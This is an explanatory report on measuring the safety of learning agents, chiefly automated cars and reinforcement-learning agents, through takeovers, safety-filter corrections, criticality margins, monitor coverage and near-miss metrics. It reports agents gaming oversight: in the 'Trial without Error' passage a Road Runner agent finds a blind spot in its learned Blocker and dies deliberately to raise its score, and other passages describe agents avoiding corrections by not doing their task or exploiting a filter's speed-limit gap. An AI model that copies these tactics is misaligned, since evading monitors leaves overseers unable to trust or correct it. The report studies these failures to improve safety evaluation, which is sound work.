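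A simulation can show no danger if its driver model is too careful. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) tested how following drivers cope with sudden braking. Its pilot run produced no contacts because the standard driver model it used keeps very large gaps, so the study had to simulate a range of drivers, from timid to aggressive. Simulated drivers can also react too little. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares generated crashes with real ones and finds that two existing generators produce drivers who hardly react just before impact.

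The right driver model also depends on its purpose. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) compares Waymo's system, in reconstructed fatal collisions, with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. That model is a demanding benchmark for an automated car, but it would be an optimistic assumption about the driver behind the car, who may be impaired or distracted.

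This matters more when the developer does the grading. Waymo's models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun its simulations with slower reactions. The company did publish diagrams of the most serious events and included contacts too minor for a police report, so it doesn't appear to have been hiding bad results. But readers still have to trust its judgment that 99.9% of takeovers were harmless. A developer could reduce the need for trust by publishing the number of contacts under several assumed response times, or by letting an outside body choose the models.

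To compare versions of a learning agent's software, a company has to grade their takeovers with the same reaction models. If it updates both the driving software and its models of how other drivers react, a fall in simulated contacts could come from either change. Waymo expects to keep refining its reaction models and notes that future ones may produce different outcomes.

### Could the agent have avoided it?

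In all eight of Waymo's airbag-level events, another driver had broken a rule or failed to yield. Better software might still have avoided the contact. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test of whether simulated crashes were avoidable. The test rewinds the simulation by one reaction time and reruns it with different settings for the planner, the part of the software that decides how to move. If some setting avoids the crash, the developer has found a fault to fix. Alternatively, the test substitutes a separate driving program trained to choose the action with the lowest chance of failure.

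The short rewind keeps the situation close to the original, but it may also make the test too lenient. Two of Waymo's simulated collisions involved a car emerging from a driveway behind an obstruction. One reaction time before impact may have been too late for any planner to respond, but a planner that had slowed down as it approached the obstruction might have avoided the collision easily.

### Counting fractions of a collision

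Schwall and colleagues suggested replacing the single outcome with probabilities. Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) did this at Nuro in *Fractional Collisions*. They identify the first moment when the other road user could have noticed the conflict. From there they simulate many possible reactions, grade the result of each, and weight it by how common that reaction is among human drivers. In one example, a cyclist crosses in front of a car. Half of the modelled drivers avoid the cyclist, 30% have a minor collision and 20% have one that causes injury. The event therefore counts as 0.3 of a minor collision and 0.2 of an injury collision.

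They also checked the method against real outcomes, which few developers have published. They reconstructed 82 conflicts between human drivers from SHRP2, 17 of which had ended in a collision. The method predicted 17.15 collisions, while a model that assumes the other driver never reacts predicted 34.

The predicted total was close to the actual one because two errors cancelled out. The method predicted only 12.6 collisions in the 17 scenes that had ended in one, but 4.56 in the 65 that had not. Some error of this kind is unavoidable, because drivers who crash have usually reacted worse than average. But it makes the predicted total depend on the mix of scenes, which Roy-Singh and colleagues chose from 33 collisions and 497 near-collisions. If the scenes they left out resembled the ones they used, the method would predict about 59 collisions for the full set, against the actual 33. This rough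 estimate would be too high if they had picked unusually dangerous near-collisions.

The method predicted 78.7 collisions from a commercial supplier's dashboard-camera videos, but 131 had occurred. Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute this partly to the supplier's selection of videos, which contained far more collisions than near-collisions. That is plausible, but it means neither test shows how accurate the method would be on an ordinary sample of traffic.

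The method also predicts severity poorly. It predicted 2.1 SHRP2 collisions in the most severe class, where there were none, and 3.2 in the mildest, where there were seven. Other simulations tend to underestimate severity. Olleja simulated crashes from SHRP2 near-crashes by assuming that the driver never responded, and these were less severe than real crashes from a German database. Part of that difference may be because crash investigators tend to study more serious cases.

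Fractions of a collision are still useful for a developer with little mileage. Nuro replayed 250,000 miles of sensor data with one of its software releases and found that the software had caused six conflicts with other vehicles. Together they added up to 0.4 of an injury collision and 1.7 minor collisions. In one of the conflicts, the car stopped needlessly after entering a lane during a right turn, and 91.5% of the modelled drivers avoided a collision. A simulation with one typical driver would have recorded no collision, despite the car's mistake.

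### Criticality: the cost of a mistake

A developer can also grade a correction by the criticality of the moment when it occurs, which is the loss to expect if the agent made mistakes from then on. This does not require predicting what the agent would have done next. A correction deserves more attention when one wrong action would be disastrous than when the agent could take ten wrong actions and recover.

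The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the true criticality of a moment t as

c(t, n) = E[R if the agent follows its policy] − E[R if it takes n random actions first]

The policy is the agent's learned rule for choosing actions, R is the total reward from t onwards, with later rewards discounted, and E is the expected value. In the video game Pong, criticality is low while the ball is far away and high when it is about to reach the agent's paddle.

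To measure how much reward an agent loses when its n actions after time t are replaced with random ones, Grushin and colleagues save the game at t, let the agent play on, and record its reward. Then they reload the game, make the replacement, let the agent resume, and record the reward again. They repeat this at least ten times, until the average loss is precise enough. This is too slow to do during operation, and traffic on a public road can't be returned to an earlier state.

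They therefore use a cheap estimate that the agent's own neural network supplies at every step. The network rates each available action, and the estimate is the gap between the best and worst ratings. A wide gap suggests that the choice matters. The estimate is noisy, so Grushin and colleagues calibrate it:

1. They run 1,000 games and pick one moment from each. For that moment they record the cheap estimate and measure the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions.
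2. For each level of the estimate and each number of actions, they find a limit that the loss stays below in 95% of cases.
3. The user chooses a tolerable loss. The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which the limit, and the limit for every smaller number tested, stays within it.

Suppose the limits at the current estimate are 0.3 points for one random action, 0.5 for two, 0.9 for four and 1.6 for eight. With a tolerance of one point, the safety margin is four actions. The agent can look up the margin in a table almost instantly.

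Because the limits come from data, their error rate can be tested. Grushin and colleagues built the limits from 800 games and checked them on the other 200. They did this for two Atari games, two agents and all six numbers of actions. The limits held in 93% to 100% of cases, and the target was 95%. Few safety proxies have had their error rates tested this way.

It is a separate question whether a small margin warns of real trouble. In Beamrider, a shooting game, Grushin and colleagues looked at the margins just before the agent lost its ship. These are the averages over 100 games for a tolerance of one point:

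| Agent (named after its training method) | Whole game | 4 steps before loss | 2 steps before | 1 step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 9.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| APE-X | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The estimate was in the top 5% of its values just before 47% of A3C's losses and 22% of APE-X's, both well above the 5% expected by chance. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising only the most critical 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of A3C's losses, but nobody intervened in the experiment to test this. A step in an Atari game lasts a fraction of a second, so a human would get the warning too late, but an automatic safeguard might respond in time.

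Grushin and colleagues point out a gap in the definition of true criticality, which measures how much is at stake if the agent errs but can miss an error the agent is already making. If the agent's policy is leading it towards destruction, random actions may do no worse, so true criticality is low just when help is most needed. In Beamrider the proxy estimate often rose anyway, probably because the network had learned that similar situations were important, but this is not guaranteed to happen elsewhere. For example, a car that has misclassified a moving van as parked may calculate little difference between braking and driving on.

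The table of margins also applies to only one fixed policy. When training updates the network, its ratings change, and the same gap may then correspond to a different loss. Collecting the data for the two games and two agents took about a week on a single computer. A developer who updates the agent weekly would need much more computing power to keep the table current.

### Weighing minor events against severe ones

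Once every event has a grade, one way to compare two versions of an agent over the same amount of operation is to combine the events into a single score, counting each severe event as w minor ones.

| | Minor events | Severe events | Score if w = 50 | Score if w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Version B | 20 | 1 | 70 | 120 |

Version B scores better if one severe event counts as 50 minor ones, and worse if it counts as 100. The ranking changes at a weight of 80, because B has 80 fewer minor events and one more severe one. Whether one severe event is worse than 80 minor ones is a value judgement, and a developer who makes it after seeing the counts can choose a weight that favours either version. It would be more honest to fix the weight in advance, or to publish the separate counts with the weight at which the ranking changes.

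Weights can at least be based on injuries. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) recommends multiplying the probability of a crash, the severity of its consequences and the exposure for each kind of traffic situation, then adding up the results. For the severity term, *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) allows a different function for each type of collision, such as frontal and side impacts. A continuous function avoids jumps between grades. Under Nuro's grading, a collision between vehicles moves from the mildest class to an injury class when the change in speed passes 6 miles per hour, although crashes at 5.9 and 6.1 are practically the same. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give lesser injuries relative to deaths.

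Even an agreed weight would not settle the comparison between A and B. Observing one severe event is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected number from 0.03 to 5.6. With a weight of 50, B's score could therefore be between about 21 and 300, even if its 20 minor events are taken as exact. Giving severe events more weight makes the score depend more on events that are too rare to estimate their rate precisely.

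If B is an update of A, the fall in minor events is solid evidence of a change, but the severe event could be due to bad luck or to a fault that the new training introduced. The developer can replay that event with version A's software. If A handles it safely under the same assumptions about everyone else, the update probably caused the event.

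## Corrections by automatic safety filters while the agent learns

Takeover counts vary with the supervisor's attention and tolerance for risk. A safety filter removes that variation because it is software that checks every action the agent proposes against the same rule and replaces those that fail. It logs each correction automatically, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether the event was reportable. By RAND's criteria, the number of corrections is therefore a feasible measure and, for a fixed filter, a reliable one. Its validity is much less certain, especially while the agent is still learning.

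The agents in this section learn by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind the criticality experiments. At each step the agent observes its state, such as its position and speed, and its policy proposes an action. The action changes the state and earns a reward, for example for moving closer to a goal. After a batch of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely. To find better actions, the agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it can't predict. A robot that explores may break itself or injure somebody. A safety filter lets it explore but blocks the actions that the filter's designers know to be dangerous.

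### How a filter decides

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, set out the usual construction. Engineers first write each safety requirement as a margin φᵢ(s) that must not fall below zero, such as the distance to a wall. The allowed states are those that meet every requirement:

S_allowed = {s : φᵢ(s) ≥ 0 for every i}

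It isn't enough to check that the next state is allowed. A car one metre from a wall at 30 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can save it. The filter therefore works with a smaller set, the states from which the agent can always stay safe. One way to define it uses a backup controller, a simple program that does something dependable such as braking to a stop:

S_safe = {s : the backup controller, starting from s, keeps every later state in S_allowed}

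The filter can check this by simulating the backup controller at every step. Engineers can instead work out the boundary of S_safe in advance and give the filter a formula for it. Checking the formula is faster, but it is hard to derive one that doesn't rule out too many safe states.

Let u be the proposed action and f(s, u) the state it leads to. A switching filter hands control to the backup controller if the proposal fails:

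u_applied = u if f(s, u) is in S_safe, and u_backup otherwise

A minimal-change filter looks for the closest action that passes:

u_applied = the action v that minimises ‖v − u‖, subject to f(s, v) being in S_safe

Designers often make the second kind stricter, so that it begins to act before the margin runs out. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) requires that h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(current state), where h is the margin that defines S_safe and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. The agent may use up the whole margin in one step if γ is 1, and half of it if γ is 0.5.

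### Ten metres from a wall

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 6 m/s towards a wall 10 m away and can brake at up to 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2b = 6²/(2 × 2) = 9 m, which leaves a margin of 1 m. The agent proposes to coast for half a second. The vehicle would then be 7 m from the wall at the same speed and would still need 9 m to stop, so the filter rejects the proposal.

A switching filter applies full braking. Half a second later the vehicle is moving at 5 m/s, 7.25 m from the wall, and needs 6.25 m to stop, so the margin is still 1 m. A minimal-change filter brakes at only about 1.3 m/s², which uses up the whole margin over the same half second. With γ at 0.5, it would brake at about 1.6 m/s² and keep half a metre of margin.

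Two proxies come out of such a log. Over N steps, they are:

share of steps corrected = (number of steps where u_applied ≠ u) / N

mean correction size = (sum of ‖u_applied − u‖ over all steps) / N

If the agent keeps proposing to coast, the switching filter corrects six of the seven half-second steps before the vehicle stops. In a run of 100 steps with no other corrections, the share of steps corrected is 6% and the mean correction is 0.12 m/s². A human supervisor would have taken over once. The share therefore measures how long the agent spent proposing unacceptable actions, and one persistent error can account for most of it.

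The mean size of corrections depends on which filter is used. The same proposal produced a correction of 2 m/s² from one filter and 1.3 m/s² from the other. Size measures how far the proposal was from an acceptable action, but it doesn't indicate how severe the situation was, since the filter would brake just as hard for a cardboard box as for a cyclist.

### The filter's part in the count

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, in 88 configurations with ten random seeds each. A seed fixes the random choices during training, and different seeds can produce very different agents. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft, in two or three dimensions, under a speed limit that gets lower as the craft approaches. After training, each agent did 100 runs with the filter on and 100 with it off.

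Some agents had trained without a filter but with a penalty for breaking the speed limit. They broke it in about one step per run, and runs typically lasted around 700 steps. Their results show how much the number of corrections depends on the filter. All the agents below used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Filter added for the test | 2D: corrections per run | 2D: violations per run, filter off | 3D: corrections per run | 3D: violations per run, filter off |
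|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, boundary worked out in advance | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Switching, backup simulated | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Minimal change, boundary worked out in advance | 135 | 1.2 | 62 | 1.3 |
| Minimal change, backup simulated | 138 | 1.0 | 724 | 1.3 |

In two dimensions, a minimal-change filter made more than 100 times as many corrections as a switching filter, although the agents followed the rules about equally well. Hamilton and colleagues explain that a switching filter intervenes only at the last moment, whereas their minimal-change filters guide the agent away from the boundary earlier. The 724 corrections in the last row covered every step of every run. The agents docked in 3% of runs with that filter on, compared with 80% with it off. The count was high because the filter was unsuited to its task, so using it to judge the agents would have led to rejecting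 good ones.

The zero correction counts are also odd. A filter that corrects nothing should leave the agent's behavior unchanged, including the 0.9 violations. Violations were recorded despite zero corrections, either because the filter missed them or because the two counters apply slightly different rules.

A filter also relies on assumptions about the machine it protects. If worn brakes cut the example vehicle's braking to 1 m/s², it needs 18 m to stop, but the filter still assumes 9 m and lets it come within 10 m of the wall at full speed. Even if the vehicle then brakes fully, it hits the wall at 4 m/s, and the log contains no violations until the collision.

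Stolz and colleagues tested this with a simulated vehicle that steers between ten obstacles under the same stopping-distance rule. They trained five policies, then changed the vehicle's mass, braking force and acceleration and ran each policy 100 times per setting. With the filter unchanged, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Updating the filter's assumptions eliminated the collisions, but with weak brakes the filter then intervened more often, so the correction count looked worse even though the vehicle had become safe. Lighter or faster-accelerating vehicles also received more corrections, yet they reached their goals at least as often as before. Correction counts from two versions of an agent are comparable only if the filter, its settings and the machine are the same.

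### Why the count falls during training

Even with everything else fixed, the count of corrections can fall for several reasons. The desirable one is that the agent has learned the constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) gives an example in which an agent plans the path of a drifting car. Early in training, the filter heavily changed the curves the agent proposed, and the car still strayed so far that the episode ended early. Later, the agent proposed safer curves and the filter changed them less. By the end, the curves were smooth and needed little correction. The comparison covers only three training episodes, so it illustrates the decline but doesn't establish how steady it was.

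Less exploration produces a similar decline. Many training algorithms begin with mostly random actions and reduce the randomness on a schedule. In a 2017 experiment discussed below, an agent learning Space Invaders chose all its actions at random at first, but only 1% of them halfway through training. Forbidden actions it proposed purely by chance would have become about 100 times rarer by then, whether or not it had learned to avoid them. A developer can check for this by saving the policy at intervals and testing every saved version with the same amount of randomness.

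An agent can also avoid corrections by not doing its task. Hamilton and colleagues trained some agents with SAC, an algorithm that explores more than PPO. On the three-dimensional docking task, with a switching filter and a penalty for each correction, these agents needed only 1.7 corrections per run, but they docked in just 0.5% of runs and usually drifted until time ran out. A correction count should therefore be reported with a measure of how much the agent accomplished.

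The most dangerous possibility is that the agent still makes errors, but now makes ones the filter cannot detect. The docking task has a small gap that allows this. The filter's speed limit is 0.2 m/s plus an allowance that grows with distance, or about 0.24 m/s at the edge of the docking zone, but the task counts any arrival above 0.2 m/s as a crash. A spacecraft arriving at 0.22 m/s would therefore crash without breaking the filter's rule.

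### When a person was the filter

A learning agent may find gaps in a safety filter by itself, as *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) showed with agents learning three Atari games. For the first four and a half hours, a person acted as the filter, watching a slowed-down game and blocking every action that would lead to an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic. The agent received a penalty for each blocked attempt. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

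In Pong, where the catastrophe was moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen, the Blocker stopped every attempt, even by an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for going there. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, an early Blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames deaths rose almost to the rate of an agent with no oversight. The agent had discovered that it could score more by dying at the right time and repeating the easy first level. It could do this in the top right corner of the screen, a position that looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training examples. A count of blocked actions would not include these deaths, because the Blocker had let them through. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes in the training data, and the retrained Blocker reduced deaths to a twentieth of the earlier rate.

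Pong supplied a different warning about low counts. Even after the agent had mastered the game, it attempted the forbidden move about once in 80 games. Saunders and colleagues tested whether randomness or continued learning was responsible:

| Trained Pong agent | Forbidden attempts per game |
|---|---|
| Still learning, some random choice | 0.012 |
| Still learning, no random choice | 0.079 |
| Learning stopped, some random choice | 0.003 |
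| Learning stopped, no random choice | 0 |

The agent's attempts at forbidden actions fell only when learning stopped. During learning, the probability that the network assigned to a forbidden action fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten. The agent kept forgetting the penalty because it had rarely encountered it recently, a known problem called catastrophic forgetting. Good results from testing a frozen version of the agent are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once training resumes.

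A human filter also takes more human time when attempts are rare. Training the Pong Blocker took 120 examples of forbidden moves, and a human spent 0.8 seconds watching each frame. The untrained agent attempted a forbidden move once every 166 frames, so collecting the examples took about four hours. With an agent that already avoided the zone and attempted one only every 100,000 frames, it would take 110 days of watching.

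Human corrections can also be used as training data. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) had a person demonstrate how to land a simulated drone, then watch the agent attempt it and take over when it went wrong. Training on these takeovers as well as the demonstrations required on average 32% less data than training on demonstrations alone. They expected the agent to need less human input as it improved. With this method, the number of takeovers should fall first in situations where the person has already intervened, so the agent's behavior in other situations remains uncertain.

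### Agents that depend on the filter

A correction count that stays high may mean that the agent has come to rely on being corrected. Switching the filter off in simulation tests this directly. Hamilton and colleagues did this with all their agents. The results below are for PPO agents that trained with a switching filter and a simulated backup. "Penalty" means that the agent lost a little reward for each correction.

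| Docking task | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Corrections per run, filter on | Violations per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 137 | 148 |
| 2D, penalty | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
| 3D, no penalty | 50% | 44% | 153 | 152 |
| 3D, penalty | 89% | 92% | 0.001 | 1.2 |

The agents in the first row clearly depended on the filter. They docked reliably with it and mostly failed without it. Although the filter had kept them within the speed limit throughout training, without it they broke the limit about as often as agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty, which averaged 144 violations per run.

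In the third row, switching off the filter made little difference to docking success, but the agents broke the speed limit in 152 steps per run. A filter-off test should so count violations as well as completed tasks. On the pendulum, by contrast, PPO agents balanced perfectly with and without the filter, and by the end of training the filter was making no corrections.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence, but that whether an agent becomes dependent is partly chance, since agents with the same settings and different seeds turned out differently. With only ten agents per row, a few unlucky seeds could account for much of the difference between the two penalty results.

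The size of the penalty probably matters too. In the docking tasks, each corrected step reduced the reward by 0.001, while a successful docking added 1. The 108 corrections in the second row therefore subtracted about 0.11 in total, much less than the reward for the docking that the filter helped the agent achieve. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to later work.

One way to tell the agent about its corrections is to record the filter's action in the training data as if the agent had chosen it. This worked very badly with PPO. Docking agents trained this way succeeded in at most 3% of runs. Pendulum agents needed 28 corrections per 200 steps and, without the filter, dropped the pendulum after about 65 steps. PPO improves a policy by evaluating the actions that policy chose, so substituting the filter's actions disrupts learning. SAC can learn from actions chosen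 by another controller, and its pendulum agents did well when trained the same way.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, got a cleaner result by using a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. They tested each version in 1,000 random layouts, where a simulated agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls.

| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
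|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The first two agents looked the same with the filter on, but with it off, the one trained without a penalty did worse than an agent that had never had a filter. Nearly all the skill that remained without the filter came from the penalty, since adding the filter to training with the penalty raised unfiltered success by less than one percentage point. The filter did make training itself safer and learning faster. Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot with both the penalty and the filter, and had it avoid obstacles and climb stairs with the filter off.

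Hamilton and colleagues likewise found that the penalty mattered more than the filter. Their most consistent agents trained with a penalty for violations and no filter, which is an option only where violations during training are harmless.

### If the filter stays on

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) argue in *Safety Filtering While Training* that an agent's dependence on a safety filter isn't a problem if the filter will also run in use, and that the agent should learn to work with the system it will be part of. An agent trained without the filter may keep choosing actions that the filter has to correct, which makes a drone jerk back and forth at the edge of its permitted space.

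They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight that was slightly too large for its permitted space, so that following the path perfectly meant breaking the rules. The maximum score was 250. Agents that had trained without a filter or penalty scored 222 alone and 200 once a filter restrained them. Agents trained with the filter also paid a penalty proportional to the square of each correction's size, and the weight on that penalty decided how they coped without it:

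| Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

The drone that scored best with the filter was almost helpless without it. Making the penalty ten times larger removed that weakness and lowered the score with the filter by about three points, well within the variation between runs. This supports the suspicion that Hamilton and colleagues' penalty was too small, although the tasks and filters differ. Without the filter, every drone still broke the limits to some extent, even those with higher penalties, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing it.

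Later work mostly strengthens the case for training agents with the same filter they will have in deployment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the performance an agent can eventually reach. Its filter allowed no violations during training on two tasks, with five seeds each. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train and operate with the same filter and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) tested an agent that did not train through its filter. The agent's task score fell and its safety declined slightly, possibly because it proposed more unsafe actions.

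The disagreement is largely about whether to judge the policy alone or together with its filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes a filter that is part of the environment, where the policy itself may propose unsafe actions, from one that is part of the policy, which is then safe by construction. If the filter is certain to stay on and remain correct, only the combination matters, and a high correction count just means that the filter handles much of the safety task. But filters can fail, as the worn brakes showed, and each correction then marks a moment when the agent would have had no other protection. A developer who intends to keep the filter still has a good reason to run the filter-off test, because it estimates how bad such a failure would be.

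### When the agent improves and its monitor gets worse

Training can weaken a safeguard even if nobody alters the safeguard. The measure to watch is coverage, the share of would-be accidents that it prevents. If an agent alone would cause e crashes per kilometre and the safeguard's coverage is c, the two together cause

crashes per kilometre = e × (1 − c)

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether it is valid to measure c once and update only e as the agent learns. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car through a city and saved it at five stages of training. A separate safety monitor, which did not learn, used laser measurements to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. Each saved version drove 2,400 test scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed every crash with emergency braking enabled for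 the last two seconds, to see whether the monitor would have prevented it.

These are the results in ordinary traffic for the second and fifth of the five versions. The third row is the product of the first two.

| | Second version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes prevented per km | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |

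The extra training made the driver 42% safer on its own, but mainly by removing errors that the monitor would have caught anyway. The share of would-be crashes that the monitor missed therefore rose from 24% to 43%, and the driver would have had to become 44% safer just to keep the car's crash rate with the monitor from rising. The number of successful interventions fell by more than half, so a developer who used it as a safety proxy would have reported excellent progress even though the car crashed as often as before.

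In heavier traffic, the car with the monitor became more dangerous. With twice as many other vehicles, the last version caused 26% fewer crashes than the second without the monitor, but 18% more with it. Averaged over all four levels of traffic, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. Assuming unchanged coverage, the researchers would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

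This resembles the drift in human supervision, where the share of dangers caught falls as supervisors relax. Here the monitoring was as close as before, and only the mix of dangers changed. Closer monitoring would therefore not have helped, though a monitor designed for the remaining errors might have.

The comparison between the second and last versions is the least favourable one. From the first version to the last, crashes with the monitor fell from 0.228 to 0.125 per kilometre in ordinary traffic, so training helped overall. The simulated car also drove far worse than any real one, and false alarms could not cause crashes in the experiment, although sudden braking can cause them in reality. Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their numbers to carry over to real vehicles, and say the experiment cannot show whether such reversals are common or rare. It does show that they can happen, which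 undermines a safety case that multiplies a new agent's error rate by an old monitor's coverage, so the developer has to test the agent and the monitor together after each update.

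## Near misses, hard braking and rule violations

Takeovers and filter corrections are recorded only when someone or something overrides the agent. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, and a relaxed supervisor may not react to a danger. The car's sensors still record where everything was, so engineers can later work out how close the car came to a collision, how hard it braked and whether it broke a rule. These measures can reveal some dangers that a takeover count misses.

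*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) explains that traffic researchers sort encounters into three levels. An interaction is any ordinary encounter between road users. A conflict is an interaction that approaches a collision according to a model of how the road users move. A near miss is a conflict that passes a severity threshold. The number of near misses therefore depends on the motion model and the threshold as well as the driving.

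### How close is close?

The oldest common measure is time to collision:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car 20 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 2 s. If the car behind is no faster than the one in front, the time to collision is infinite. A common threshold for a serious conflict is 1.5 s.

The formula assumes that both vehicles keep their speed and heading, which produces false alarms. Suppose a car brakes steadily at 2.5 m/s² to stop two metres behind a stationary queue, as drivers do all day. When it has two metres left to travel, it is moving at 3.2 m/s with a gap of four metres, so its time to collision is under 1.3 s. This ordinary stop would count as a serious conflict. Modified time to collision avoids the mistake by including acceleration. It is the smallest positive t that solves

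gap = closing speed × t + ½ × a × t²

where a is the rate at which the closing speed is growing. For the car behind the queue, a is −2.5 m/s² and the equation has no solution, so there is no conflict. In the first example, if the car in front starts braking at 4 m/s², the time to collision falls from 2 s to about 1.5 s.

Both versions miss a car that follows five metres behind another when both are travelling at 20 m/s. The gap isn't closing, so neither formula predicts a collision, but the follower would have almost no time to respond if the leader braked. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* calls this the blind region of car-following. A safety envelope covers it by asking how much room the follower would need if the leader braked hard:

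required gap = v·ρ + v²/2b − v₀²/2b₀

Here v and b are the follower's speed and braking, v₀ and b₀ are the leader's, and ρ is the follower's response time. With equal speeds and equal braking, the required gap is v·ρ. At 20 m/s, a response time of 1 s requires a gap of 20 m, so following at 5 m is a violation. If the developer assumes its software responds in 0.2 s, the required gap is only 4 m and following at 5 m is no longer a violation. Counts of envelope violations from two companies are comparable only if both make the same assumptions.

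For crossing paths, researchers often use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a patch of road and the next one entering it. If the van from the side street clears the lane and the test car reaches the same spot one second later, the post-encroachment time is 1 s. Salah and colleagues note that the measure is fairly insensitive to errors in the recorded paths, but that it can't be used for warnings because it is known only after the encounter. It can also miss a successful emergency stop. If the test car brakes hard to a halt and waits five seconds before driving on, the measured time is long enough to make the encounter look safe.

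Conventional time to collision works along a single line, so it can't detect a sideswipe, where two vehicles drift into each other's sides. Two-dimensional versions project each vehicle's outline forward to find when the outlines first overlap. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, simulated 30 encounters in which a lorry with a trailer cut in front of a car. An existing two-dimensional formula, which assumes that both vehicles point the same way, identified 7 of the 15 sideswipes. Their version, which allows the cab and trailer to point in different directions, identified 14. The choice of formula can also change the number of near misses counted between ordinary vehicles. Salah and colleagues cite a finding that one-dimensional values differ from two-dimensional ones by roughly 20%, even below 1.5 s.

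None of these times measures how severe a collision would be. A gap of 20 m closing at 10 m/s and a gap of 4 m closing at 2 m/s both give a time to collision of 2 s, but the first could end in an injury and the second in a scratched bumper.

Measurement errors add to the uncertainty. With a gap of 5 m and a closing speed of 2.5 m/s, the time to collision is 2 s, but an error of 1 m/s in the closing speed could make it anything from 1.4 s to 3.3 s. Tracking software also tends to lose or confuse vehicles where their paths meet, which is where near misses happen. Salah and colleagues therefore warn that a system can do well on standard detection tests and still produce paths too broken for safety analysis. If the measurements come from a learning agent's own perception software, the near-miss count can also rise without any change in driving, because an update that improves tracking may reveal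 near misses that the previous version overlooked. To compare two versions, a developer should process both sets of recordings with the same tracking software.

### Hard braking

Braking is easier to measure than closeness, because a car can record its own deceleration without tracking anyone else. The braking a car needs to avoid hitting something ahead is

required deceleration = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

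At 10 m/s with a 20 m gap, the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² to stop in time, which is moderate braking. If it does nothing for one second, the gap shrinks to 10 m and the required braking doubles to 5 m/s². California counts braking above that level as hard. Hard braking can therefore mean that the agent noticed a hazard late, but it can also be the right response, as when the van pulls out only 10 m ahead.

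Sometimes a car brakes hard unnecessarily, for example because its software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from ISO 21448, a safety standard for systems that can cause harm without any component failing. In the example, an emergency braking system brakes when it shouldn't, and another vehicle may hit the car from behind or the occupants may fall. The example requires that such false braking happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this limit is strict, since most false braking doesn't lead to a collision.

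A count of hard braking combines prompt responses to other people's errors, late responses to visible hazards, and braking for things that aren't hazards, such as shadows. An update could lower the count by making the agent look further ahead, or by making it ignore some real hazards as well as shadows. To separate the types of braking, a reviewer can find when the hazard first became visible and compare the braking required at that moment with the braking the car used. If 2.5 m/s² would have been enough and the car used 6 m/s², it reacted late or too strongly. If there was no hazard, the event belongs in a separate count.

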